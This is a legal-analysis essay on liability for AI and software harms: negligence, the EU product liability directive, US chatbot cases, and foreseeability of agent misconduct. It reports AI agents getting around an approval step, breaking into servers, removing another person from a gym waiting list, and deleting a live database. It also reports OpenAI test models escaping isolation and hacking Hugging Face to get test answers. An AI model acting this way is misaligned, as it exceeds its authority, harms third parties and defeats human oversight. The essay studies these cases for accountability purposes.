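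Sher's view is more plausible for mild blame. It seems fair to expect the technician to feel bad and accept criticism. It is much less plausible that someone could deserve blame in proportion to a $460 million loss for losing count once, and Rosen avoids that conclusion by requiring a knowing lapse.

The dispute matters less for companies, because an investigator can often find an earlier decision made with more information. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly trading on leftover test data. The SEC found that the firm fixed that problem without asking more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that treating bugs as inevitable gives makers an excuse. Knight's record shows why the excuse is weak, because even though no firm can prevent every mistake, it can limit the damage one mistake can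 do.

Courts don't need to resolve this dispute before awarding compensation. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English landowner built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person.

### Careless conduct and unsafe products

A bug does not by itself prove negligence, since even careful programmers make mistakes. In AI cases, English courts will probably look at whether the defendant tested the system adequately, built in enough safeguards, monitored the risks and could have foreseen the harm, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

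Sometimes an accident is itself enough evidence of carelessness. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. That approach suits plain malfunctions but is harder to use when a model makes a mistake that a careful person might also have made, such as misreading an ambiguous message.

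Product liability depends on the product's safety rather than the maker's conduct, but in England it covers little software. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods and electricity. According to Clyde & Co, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a smart fridge may count as a product but a standalone AI system probably does not. An AI system is not electricity merely because its output travels through wires. This result is hard to defend, because someone injured by faulty code may be able to claim without proving carelessness if the code came inside a fridge, but probably not if they downloaded it.

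### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes that distinction by defining software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, appear in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final text before publication. Under the recitals, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and manufacturers include AI system providers and businesses that develop products for their own use. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover a mistake in an e-book. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

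A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The test concerns the expectations of the public at large, and a maker cannot make a dangerous product acceptable by listing its dangers in a warning. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how people will foreseeably use the product, which can include a user's lapse of concentration;
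- the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale;
- the foreseeable effect on it of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones;
- when it left the manufacturer's control, if the manufacturer kept control after the sale.

This test does not depend on the maker's specification, so it is much better suited to learned behaviour than the American idea of a departure from intended design. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Under the provision on connected products, a booking agent that is safe on its own could still be defective because it fails when it receives ordinary messages from another firm's agent. The directive doesn't settle how many mistakes the public must tolerate from a system that everybody knows is sometimes wrong.

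Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the European Union has made this easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form.

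The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

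A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Under the European Union's recitals, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make causation hard to prove. The presumption helps most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, and may add little where claimants ordinarily have to show only that something is more likely than not. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

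Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if it came from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. This "development risk" defence is hard to reconcile with the statement about unexpected behaviour. A developer might say that nobody could have predicted a particular failure, and the victim might reply that everybody knew that models of this type fail unpredictably. The victim has the better argument, because otherwise the least understood systems would carry the least legal risk for their sellers. But courts will have to decide how specific the undiscoverable defect must be.

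The victim can sue the manufacturer of the whole product, the manufacturer of a defective component, or both, and recover the full loss from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. Distributors and some online platforms can become liable if they fail to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. These businesses cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the victim. If the product was defective, a hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but carelessness by the victim can reduce it.

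Under the directive, a natural person can recover only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Damage to the defective product itself does not count, nor does damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive would not cover any of Knight Capital's losses.

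These rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Under the recitals, a substantial modification, including one that results from an AI system's continuous learning, counts as putting the product on the market again. An AI product launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial modification, but not after every routine update.

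Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were late. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

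Delay in passing a directive into national law matters to victims because a directive does not itself impose duties on private companies. Courts in a late country must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who still loses out may have a claim against the state. National laws also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes the development risk defence, as the directive allows. Finland and Sweden also proposed an easier threshold for the presumption about technical complexity, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

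### AI as a product in American courts

American courts have long distinguished products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. But the court suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

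Chatbots make this distinction difficult because they are software whose output is mostly words. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let Garcia proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

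Judge Conway decided only whether Garcia's allegations could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Her distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to a missing age check, but much harder to apply to a model that learned to flatter users or keep them talking, because that behaviour results from the design and also consists entirely of expression.

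Other courts have been less receptive to product claims about online services. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products under product liability law, but she allowed negligence claims to continue. In *Patterson v. Meta* (July 2025), a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims that recommendation algorithms were defective products that had helped radicalise the gunman in a mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority relied on section 230 and the First Amendment, so a claim may fail even if a court accepts that the service is a product. Product liability is mainly state law, and one state's ruling does not bind another state's courts. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would class AI systems as products nationwide.

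The label matters less in claims about design and warnings, where American courts usually ask what a reasonable alternative would have been, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. It matters most for a coding mistake, where a plaintiff could rely on the departure from the intended design and would not have to prove carelessness.

### The dropped zero

The rival whose food spoiled in the cold-storage example cannot use the European directive. The directive compensates only natural persons, so a company cannot claim. Even a sole trader would fail, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, which includes stock kept for sale. A family could claim if the pallets had held food they had bought for a wedding. England's 1987 Act would not help the rival either, since it also excludes business property and probably does not cover the booking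 software.

A business has better prospects in the United States, where product liability can cover damage to commercial property other than the product itself. If the court treated the booking software as a product, the dropped zero would strongly support strict liability, because the software plainly did something its maker never intended.

Elsewhere the rival would have to prove negligence, and its best claim is against the maker of the booking software. Anyone who writes software for cold-store bookings can foresee that cancelling the wrong booking may spoil someone's food. Dropped leading zeros are a familiar problem, and a test with a booking number that starts with zero would have caught this bug. Without the bug, both carriers would have cancelled booking 0417 and the rival's goods would have stayed cold. Because the spoiled food is physical damage, the rival also avoids courts' usual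 reluctance to compensate purely financial loss in negligence. The maker should therefore pay the $90,000.

The carriers are liable only if they were careless themselves. They bought software to do a routine job and had no obvious reason to distrust it. That would change if the program had cancelled the wrong booking before, or if its receipts showed "417" and the carriers had set up their agents to ignore the mismatch. The wholesaler gave the right number and did nothing wrong.

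The programmer who wrote the faulty line is unlikely to pay anything, because the rival will sue the employer. Whether the programmer deserves blame depends on facts the court may never need to establish. A programmer who knew the code needed testing but didn't test it deserves blame even on Rosen's view, while one who tested carefully but overlooked this one case deserves at most the mild criticism that Sher's view supports.

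## When an agent departs from its instructions

An AI agent can cause harm even when its user asked for something innocent and nobody can find a mistake in its code. IMDA's working group discussed a real case in which a software company's agent had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

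If an agent departs from its instructions and injures a stranger, the company's natural defense to a negligence claim is that nobody could have foreseen it. The claim then depends on whether the injury was foreseeable.

### Risk, type and manner of harm

Foreseeability matters at two stages of a negligence claim. The court first asks whether the defendant should have foreseen a risk of harm to someone in the claimant's position. If not, the defendant owed no duty of care. The court later asks whether the harm was of a foreseeable type, because otherwise the loss is too remote. Courts generally don't ask whether anyone could have foreseen the particular chain of events that led to the harm.

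The leading case on whether the manner of harm must be foreseeable is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy of eight knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), by contrast, a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The court accepted that the ship's operators could have foreseen oil fouling the wharf but not a fire, so they did not have to pay for the fire damage.

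Some of IMDA's group thought that this rule removes much of the difficulty with AI agents, because the surprise is usually in how the harm happens. They gave the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could lose people money. The example is less convincing than it looks, because the theft harms strangers rather than the company's own clients, who would bear the losses from bad trades. To be liable, the company must have been able to foresee harm to people like those strangers.

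Lawyers can also describe the same harm broadly or narrowly. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the worker lost. That decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*.

### Whether unpredictability is itself foreseeable

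Other members of the group argued that everyone knows AI agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds, deploys or uses one has foreseen that it might do something unexpected and has accepted the risk. They also pointed out that companies choose how much autonomy to give an agent.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) develops this argument for American law. Developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making systems that people can understand and predict, and Abungu thinks it is unfair for them to escape liability because of unpredictability they chose. Abungu therefore argues that courts should accept broad categories of foreseeable harm, such as physical injury from an agent's misalignment or malfunction, when deciding whether a developer owed a duty. Courts should still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury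 was too remote.

Developers choose an opaque model only in a limited sense, because they have no equally capable model that they fully understand. Often their only alternative is to use no model. They have much more freedom to decide what the model may do without asking.

The main objection is that "something unexpected may happen" is true of every agent. If that counts as foresight, the test excludes nothing, and a careful company can't use it to decide what to guard against. IMDA's group recognised that foreseeability would remain a problem unless somebody named a type of harm. Abungu names one, physical injury, but the article covers only personal injury, and in most known incidents with agents, people have lost data, money or time.

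A narrower version of the argument still holds despite this objection: an agent may break into a computer system to get past an obstacle. That behavior is specific enough for a company to test for. The security expert Bruce Schneier recalls in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he used an example much like the Australian gym booking in his talks before it happened, so a developer could hardly call that type of act unimaginable now.

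*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that foreseeing an AI agent's behaviour depends largely on the developer's own investigations, because people cannot be expected to predict behaviour so unlike their own, and that developers currently have little incentive to investigate. Negligence law partly addresses this problem, because a developer that skips ordinary tests cannot defend itself by saying it did not know what they would have found.

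### Alice's assistant

IMDA's group applied these rules to an invented case. Company Y provides Alice with a general-purpose agent that can operate a web browser. Y's terms forbid illegal use, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and make users responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent access to a document that contains her personal and card details and is hosted by a cloud provider, Z. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

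One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent can't open the document because Z's service is down for maintenance, so it breaks into Z's servers to get the details. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. Other customers' documents become public, and identity thieves use them to steal from some of those customers. The agent's written reasoning, which may not be reliable evidence, indicates that it would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

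| Party | What it controlled | What care could require | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in guardrails | Train the model to obey users and refuse illegal acts, and disclose known weaknesses | How much disobedience is acceptable |
| Tooling provider | The browser tool, which worked correctly | Perhaps block sites known to be harmful | Whether it must police what an agent does with a working tool |
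| Company Y | The agent's design, testing and approval features | Test for disobedience and unsafe acts, offer human oversight, disclose remaining risks | Whether a general warning is enough |
| Alice | Her instructions and supervision | Tell the agent to ask first, as she did | Whether an ordinary user must watch an agent at midnight |
| Cloud provider Z | Its own security | Industry-standard protection, which it had | Whether it must take special precautions against agents |

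The group thought the break-in could have happened even if all the defendants had taken reasonable care, because guardrails on general-purpose agents have limits. A Singapore court might also think the victims too distant for Y to owe them a duty of care, since Y had no dealings with Z or Z's other customers. A duty to them would come close to a duty to the whole world. The defendants could also argue that the losses were too remote because hacking was such an abnormal escalation from running errands.

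Whether Y was careful depends on what its tests showed, which the example leaves out. Suppose the agent ignores an instruction to ask first in one of every 10,000 tasks, and Y's customers give it a million tasks a day. Y can expect about 100 such failures a day, though it cannot predict which customers they will affect. Most will be harmless. But if the tests showed that some of these failures involved breaking into other people's systems, Y could not plausibly call Alice's case unforeseeable, and a general warning to Alice would not help Z.

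### The gym waiting list

The Australian fitness-class incident, which ABC News reported three months after IMDA published its paper, closely resembles Alice's case. The user, whom ABC called Andrew, used OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model operate a person's accounts and devices, to book his morning workouts. The agent got around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. It removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third, and then told him it couldn't undo the change.

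The story comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, took the report seriously enough to publish advice the next day. ASD (2026) told individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, particularly when these may affect other people.

Andrew is in a weaker position than Alice. Nobody can move up a waiting list unless somebody else moves down or leaves, so he was asking about something that would put another customer at some disadvantage. The agent had also just told him that it could book far beyond the permitted period, which warned him that it did not follow the gym's rules. Alice had no such warning and had told her agent to check with her.

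The gym's software was also at fault. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the software had no safeguard to stop one customer from cancelling another's place. Z, by contrast, had standard protections. The displaced gym-goer would still have trouble suing anyone, because a place on a waiting list is worth almost nothing in damages.

### PocketOS and Hugging Face

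Larger losses have occurred when companies used agents in their own work. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude model, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. IMDA cites the incident as one that happened despite safeguards. The deletion harmed PocketOS and the rental businesses that lost access to their records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both Cursor and Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway recovered the data and changed its service so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

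No court has ruled on who should bear that loss. PocketOS had contracts with both its suppliers and the rental businesses, so the terms of those contracts would probably matter more than foreseeability. Claiming that the deletion was unforeseeable would be a poor defence, since accidental deletion is one of the most familiar risks of giving anyone access to a live database.

In the best-known incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safeguards removed and in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but they left the environment and did so to get the answers to the test.

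Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." OpenAI later admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

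OpenAI would find it hard to argue that this type of harm was unforeseeable, because it was measuring the models' ability to break into computers and had isolated them for that reason. A negligence claim would therefore depend on whether its isolation and monitoring were good enough. The claim would also be simpler than one over Alice's agent, because OpenAI trained the models, built and ran the test, and set the goal.

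Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Once it knew, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that he also praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. Criminal hacking laws are hard to apply here because they usually require intent.

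The main legal consequence so far is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a wrong that endangers the public at large, and wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

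Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Only incidents that happened before July would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. The publicity also affects other companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the next organisation in this position to find it harder to plead that it could not have foreseen the consequences (*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face*, 2026).

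### Autonomy as an excuse

A company might go further and argue that it is not responsible because the AI system acted by itself. Air Canada came close to arguing this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

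A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy because Moffatt was a customer and any airline can foresee that customers will rely on the fare information on its website. A stranger injured by an agent's bizarre act has a much harder case.

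California adopted a similar principle in AB 316, a statute the governor approved in October 2025. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that the statute prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence. But it expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Company Y could not escape liability by arguing that the agent hacked Z on its own initiative, but it could still argue that nobody in its position would have foreseen a hack.

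The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes much the same approach to English law. It considers developers and deployers "highly likely" to be liable for a system's autonomous acts, except those of an unforeseeable kind. The taskforce adds, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, that much depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, how autonomous it is, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

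The Taskforce's wording is slightly more favourable to defendants than the rule in *Hughes*, because the kind of act must be foreseeable as well as the kind of harm. Y might have foreseen that its agent could expose somebody's data by accident but not that it would break into a server. However, the Taskforce's draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", and CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that the definition was meant to capture an unpredictable relationship between input and output. A defendant can hardly claim to be surprised that such a system behaved unpredictably. The exception will probably be narrow, and it should shrink as more incidents become public.

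### Agents compared with employees

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employee disobeyed orders. The employer profits from the work, directs it and can insure against its risks. The same is true of a business that runs an AI agent, so it may seem odd that the business is in a better legal position when software does the job.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit. It does not extend to AI tools because software owes nobody a duty of care and so cannot commit a wrong. A court could instead ask whether the act would have been careless if a person had done it. This test works when an agent misquotes a fare, but it is harder to apply to mistakes that no person would make. Employees can also lose their jobs or be sued, whereas the law can deter only the companies behind an AI agent.

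English law has another way to reach a similar result. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the Taskforce's final statement includes more on non-delegable duties, which a person cannot discharge by giving the work to someone else. A school, for example, can owe its pupils such a duty. If the school gave that work to an AI agent and the work fell below the required standard, the school could be liable without anyone having to treat the agent as an employee.

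Yao compares agents with human workers more selectively, sorting interactions by who did the planning and giving each type its own legal parallel.

| Type of interaction | Example | Legal parallel | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the person controls each step | Editing text | Defective products and missing warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An agent asked to arrange meetings at the Davos forum agrees to a sponsorship of about $31,000 | Hiring an independent contractor | Mainly the developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
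| Joint planning: the agent advises and the person acts | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | A professional relying on a consultant | The professional, or the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues a new aim | A companion chatbot begins to encourage self-harm | An employee on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job | The developer, under strict product liability |

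A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident. It would check the agent's logs for a goal set by the user, a chain of smaller goals leading from that goal to the harmful step, and the agent's permissions. It would also ask whether the agent did something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting third parties, without getting confirmation.

Alice's case counts as joint planning under this scheme, because the agent broke into Z's servers to book her class. Alice would not be liable, because she did not choose or approve the method. Y probably would be, for letting the agent take such a step without confirmation. This seems fair to Alice. She told the model to ask first, but a model can disregard an instruction. Yao wants developers to build the confirmation step into the system. That would be safer, although the agent that released its own bug fix also got past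 an approval step.

The parallels are weakest when Yao uses them to hold the developer liable. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the employee is normally liable and the employer is not. An AI agent cannot pay, so Yao transfers liability to the developer by treating the agent's ability to drift as a design defect. The law of frolics does not support this transfer, though it may be good policy, and the developer could still contest whether the design was defective. It will also be hard to tell whether an agent used a bad method to pursue its assigned aim or adopted a new aim. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its work. Yao treats the incident as a mixture of joint planning and drift.

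*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, to classify AI systems like dogs, by how dangerous they are and whether an owner can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, a system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, and a dangerous system with no accountable owner is a wolf. Farrar presents the Hugging Face intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned and ran the models involved, so they were closer to pit bulls that had escaped their owner's control.

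Comparing AI agents to dogs avoids the main problem with comparing them to employees, because nobody has to pretend that a dog committed a legal wrong. The traditional common-law rule makes an owner strictly liable if the owner knew that the particular animal was dangerous. A dog bite puts only that dog's owner on notice, but copies of an AI model share the same tendencies, so one well-publicised incident can put everyone who runs the model on notice.

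## When agents that each work as designed cause harm together

In the incidents above, at least one agent did something that its user had not asked for and its maker had not intended. Even when every agent works as designed, their actions can combine to cause harm.

### Telling interaction from faults and attacks

A loss counts as interaction harm only if all of these are true:

- Two or more systems affected one another, either by exchanging messages or by changing something they both respond to, such as a price.
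- Nobody misused any of them.
- Each one met its own specification.
- The loss would not have happened if each had run without the others.

The third condition excludes cases where a faulty agent happens to belong to a group. For example, if the booking software drops a zero and two carriers' agents cancel the same wrong booking, the bug explains the whole loss, which would have happened with only one carrier.

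Chains of small errors are harder to classify. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. A model reading the text could at first correctly answer about 96% of factual questions about an article, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%, a loss of about 6% per rewrite. If the specification had required each rewriting agent to preserve every fact, every agent would have breached it. If it had required them to preserve only nearly all the facts, every agent might have passed its own test, and the problem would be the length of the chain.

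The second condition excludes attacks that spread from agent to agent. Researchers have shown in simulation that one doctored image can "infect" a network of up to a million agents through their ordinary conversations. The number of steps this takes grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so going from a thousand agents to a million roughly doubles it. Although most of those agents pass the image on innocently, the person who made it is a misuser like any other.

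The criminologist Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, makes much the same distinction between "maliciously aligned" systems and unplanned deviance that emerges as agents interact. The first category includes a single malicious agent that somebody plants in an innocent network. Campedelli considers human responsibility direct in the first case and diffuse in the second. People are still responsible in the second case, though, and several may each have been careless in a small way.

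### Coordination, conflict and shared models

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures by what the agents are trying to achieve. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one without being worse for any other. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people wanted competition, as when pricing programs keep prices high. It raises separate legal questions about agreement and intent.

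In a simulated driving experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one model to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in America, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but the problem doesn't depend on weak models, because each driver followed its rule correctly and either rule works if everybody follows it. Whoever puts an American-trained car on Indian roads makes a mistake that testing the car in America could not reveal.

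Conflict can arise from ordinary self-interest. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five boats can take 10 tonnes each month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow back to 50, and the next month's fishing empties the lake. No boat has broken a rule or taken an outrageous catch. When researchers ran 15 language models through similar problems with fish, pasture and pollution, even the best models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. Better models should reduce miscoordination, because agents with the same goal benefit from communicating. They may not reduce conflict, since an agent that is better at pursuing its owner's interests may take more fish.

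Agents that run on the same model create a different problem because their mistakes coincide. Suppose two carriers' agents each misread one message in a hundred, which meets the 99% accuracy their makers promised. If the mistakes are independent, both agents will misread about one message in 10,000. If both run the same model and misread the same wording, that could rise to nearly one in a hundred. A business that relies on the second agent to check the first would then have almost no protection, even though each agent performed as promised.

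### The $23.7 million book about flies

Feedback loops are easiest to follow in a case with two very simple programs. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen describes how a colleague went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page for days and worked out what was happening, then posted the story on 22 April 2011. Gregory (2011) records that date in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*.

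Two established booksellers were setting their prices by program. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. One full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

and after *n* rounds the price was the starting price times 1.2684 to the power *n*. At about 27% a day, it doubled roughly every three days.

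The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed to $134.97. If the same two rules had simply carried on from there, the prices would have gone like this:

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $106.23 | $134.97 |
| 1 | $134.74 | $171.20 |
| 2 | $170.91 | $217.16 |
| 10 | about $1,150 | about $1,460 |
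| 30 | about $133,000 | about $169,000 |
| 50 | about $15.5 million | about $19.7 million |

Both rules make commercial sense. By pricing just below its rival, profnath had the cheapest new copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book. It had a better reputation with customers, so it could list a copy at a markup and buy profnath's if anyone ordered. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either rule would have changed the seller's price once and then left it there. The prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was above 1, and neither seller could calculate that product from its own program alone. If bordeebook had used a markup of 1.001, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have drifted towards zero.

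Nobody seems to have lost more than a sale, so no court had to consider the matter. If someone had, the sellers would have had little defense because, as Eisen notes, neither program had a "built-in sanity check". A price ceiling of, say, $1,000 would have taken one line of code and would have worked without either seller knowing the other's rule.

### The Flash Crash and the trader in London

A much larger loop may have occurred on 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in roughly 15 minutes before recovering most of it. The two main American market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint explanation that September.

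A fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them rapidly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, which gave the trading firms more contracts to trade with one another. The loop stopped when an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds.

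On that account, the crash came almost entirely from the way the programs interacted. The fund's program sold 9% of trading volume, as its users had instructed, and the trading firms' programs avoided holding contracts for long, as their owners wanted. The weak point was the fund's instruction, which used heavy volume as a sign of willing buyers and set no minimum price.

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, gives other traders and their programs a false signal that many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash.

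How much they contributed is disputed. Sarao had switched his program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and he used similar tactics on many other days when nothing dramatic happened, so the market must have been fragile for other reasons. Later research cited in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* concluded that the high-frequency programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances.

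Calling a loss an interaction harm implies that nobody misused any of the systems, and investigators can easily be wrong about that. Here the official account included no manipulator for almost five years. Finding one did not clear everyone else. A person who leaves a fire hazard in a building can still be careless even if an arsonist uses it, and a selling program with no minimum price was a hazard with or without Sarao.

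### Two weeks with six agents

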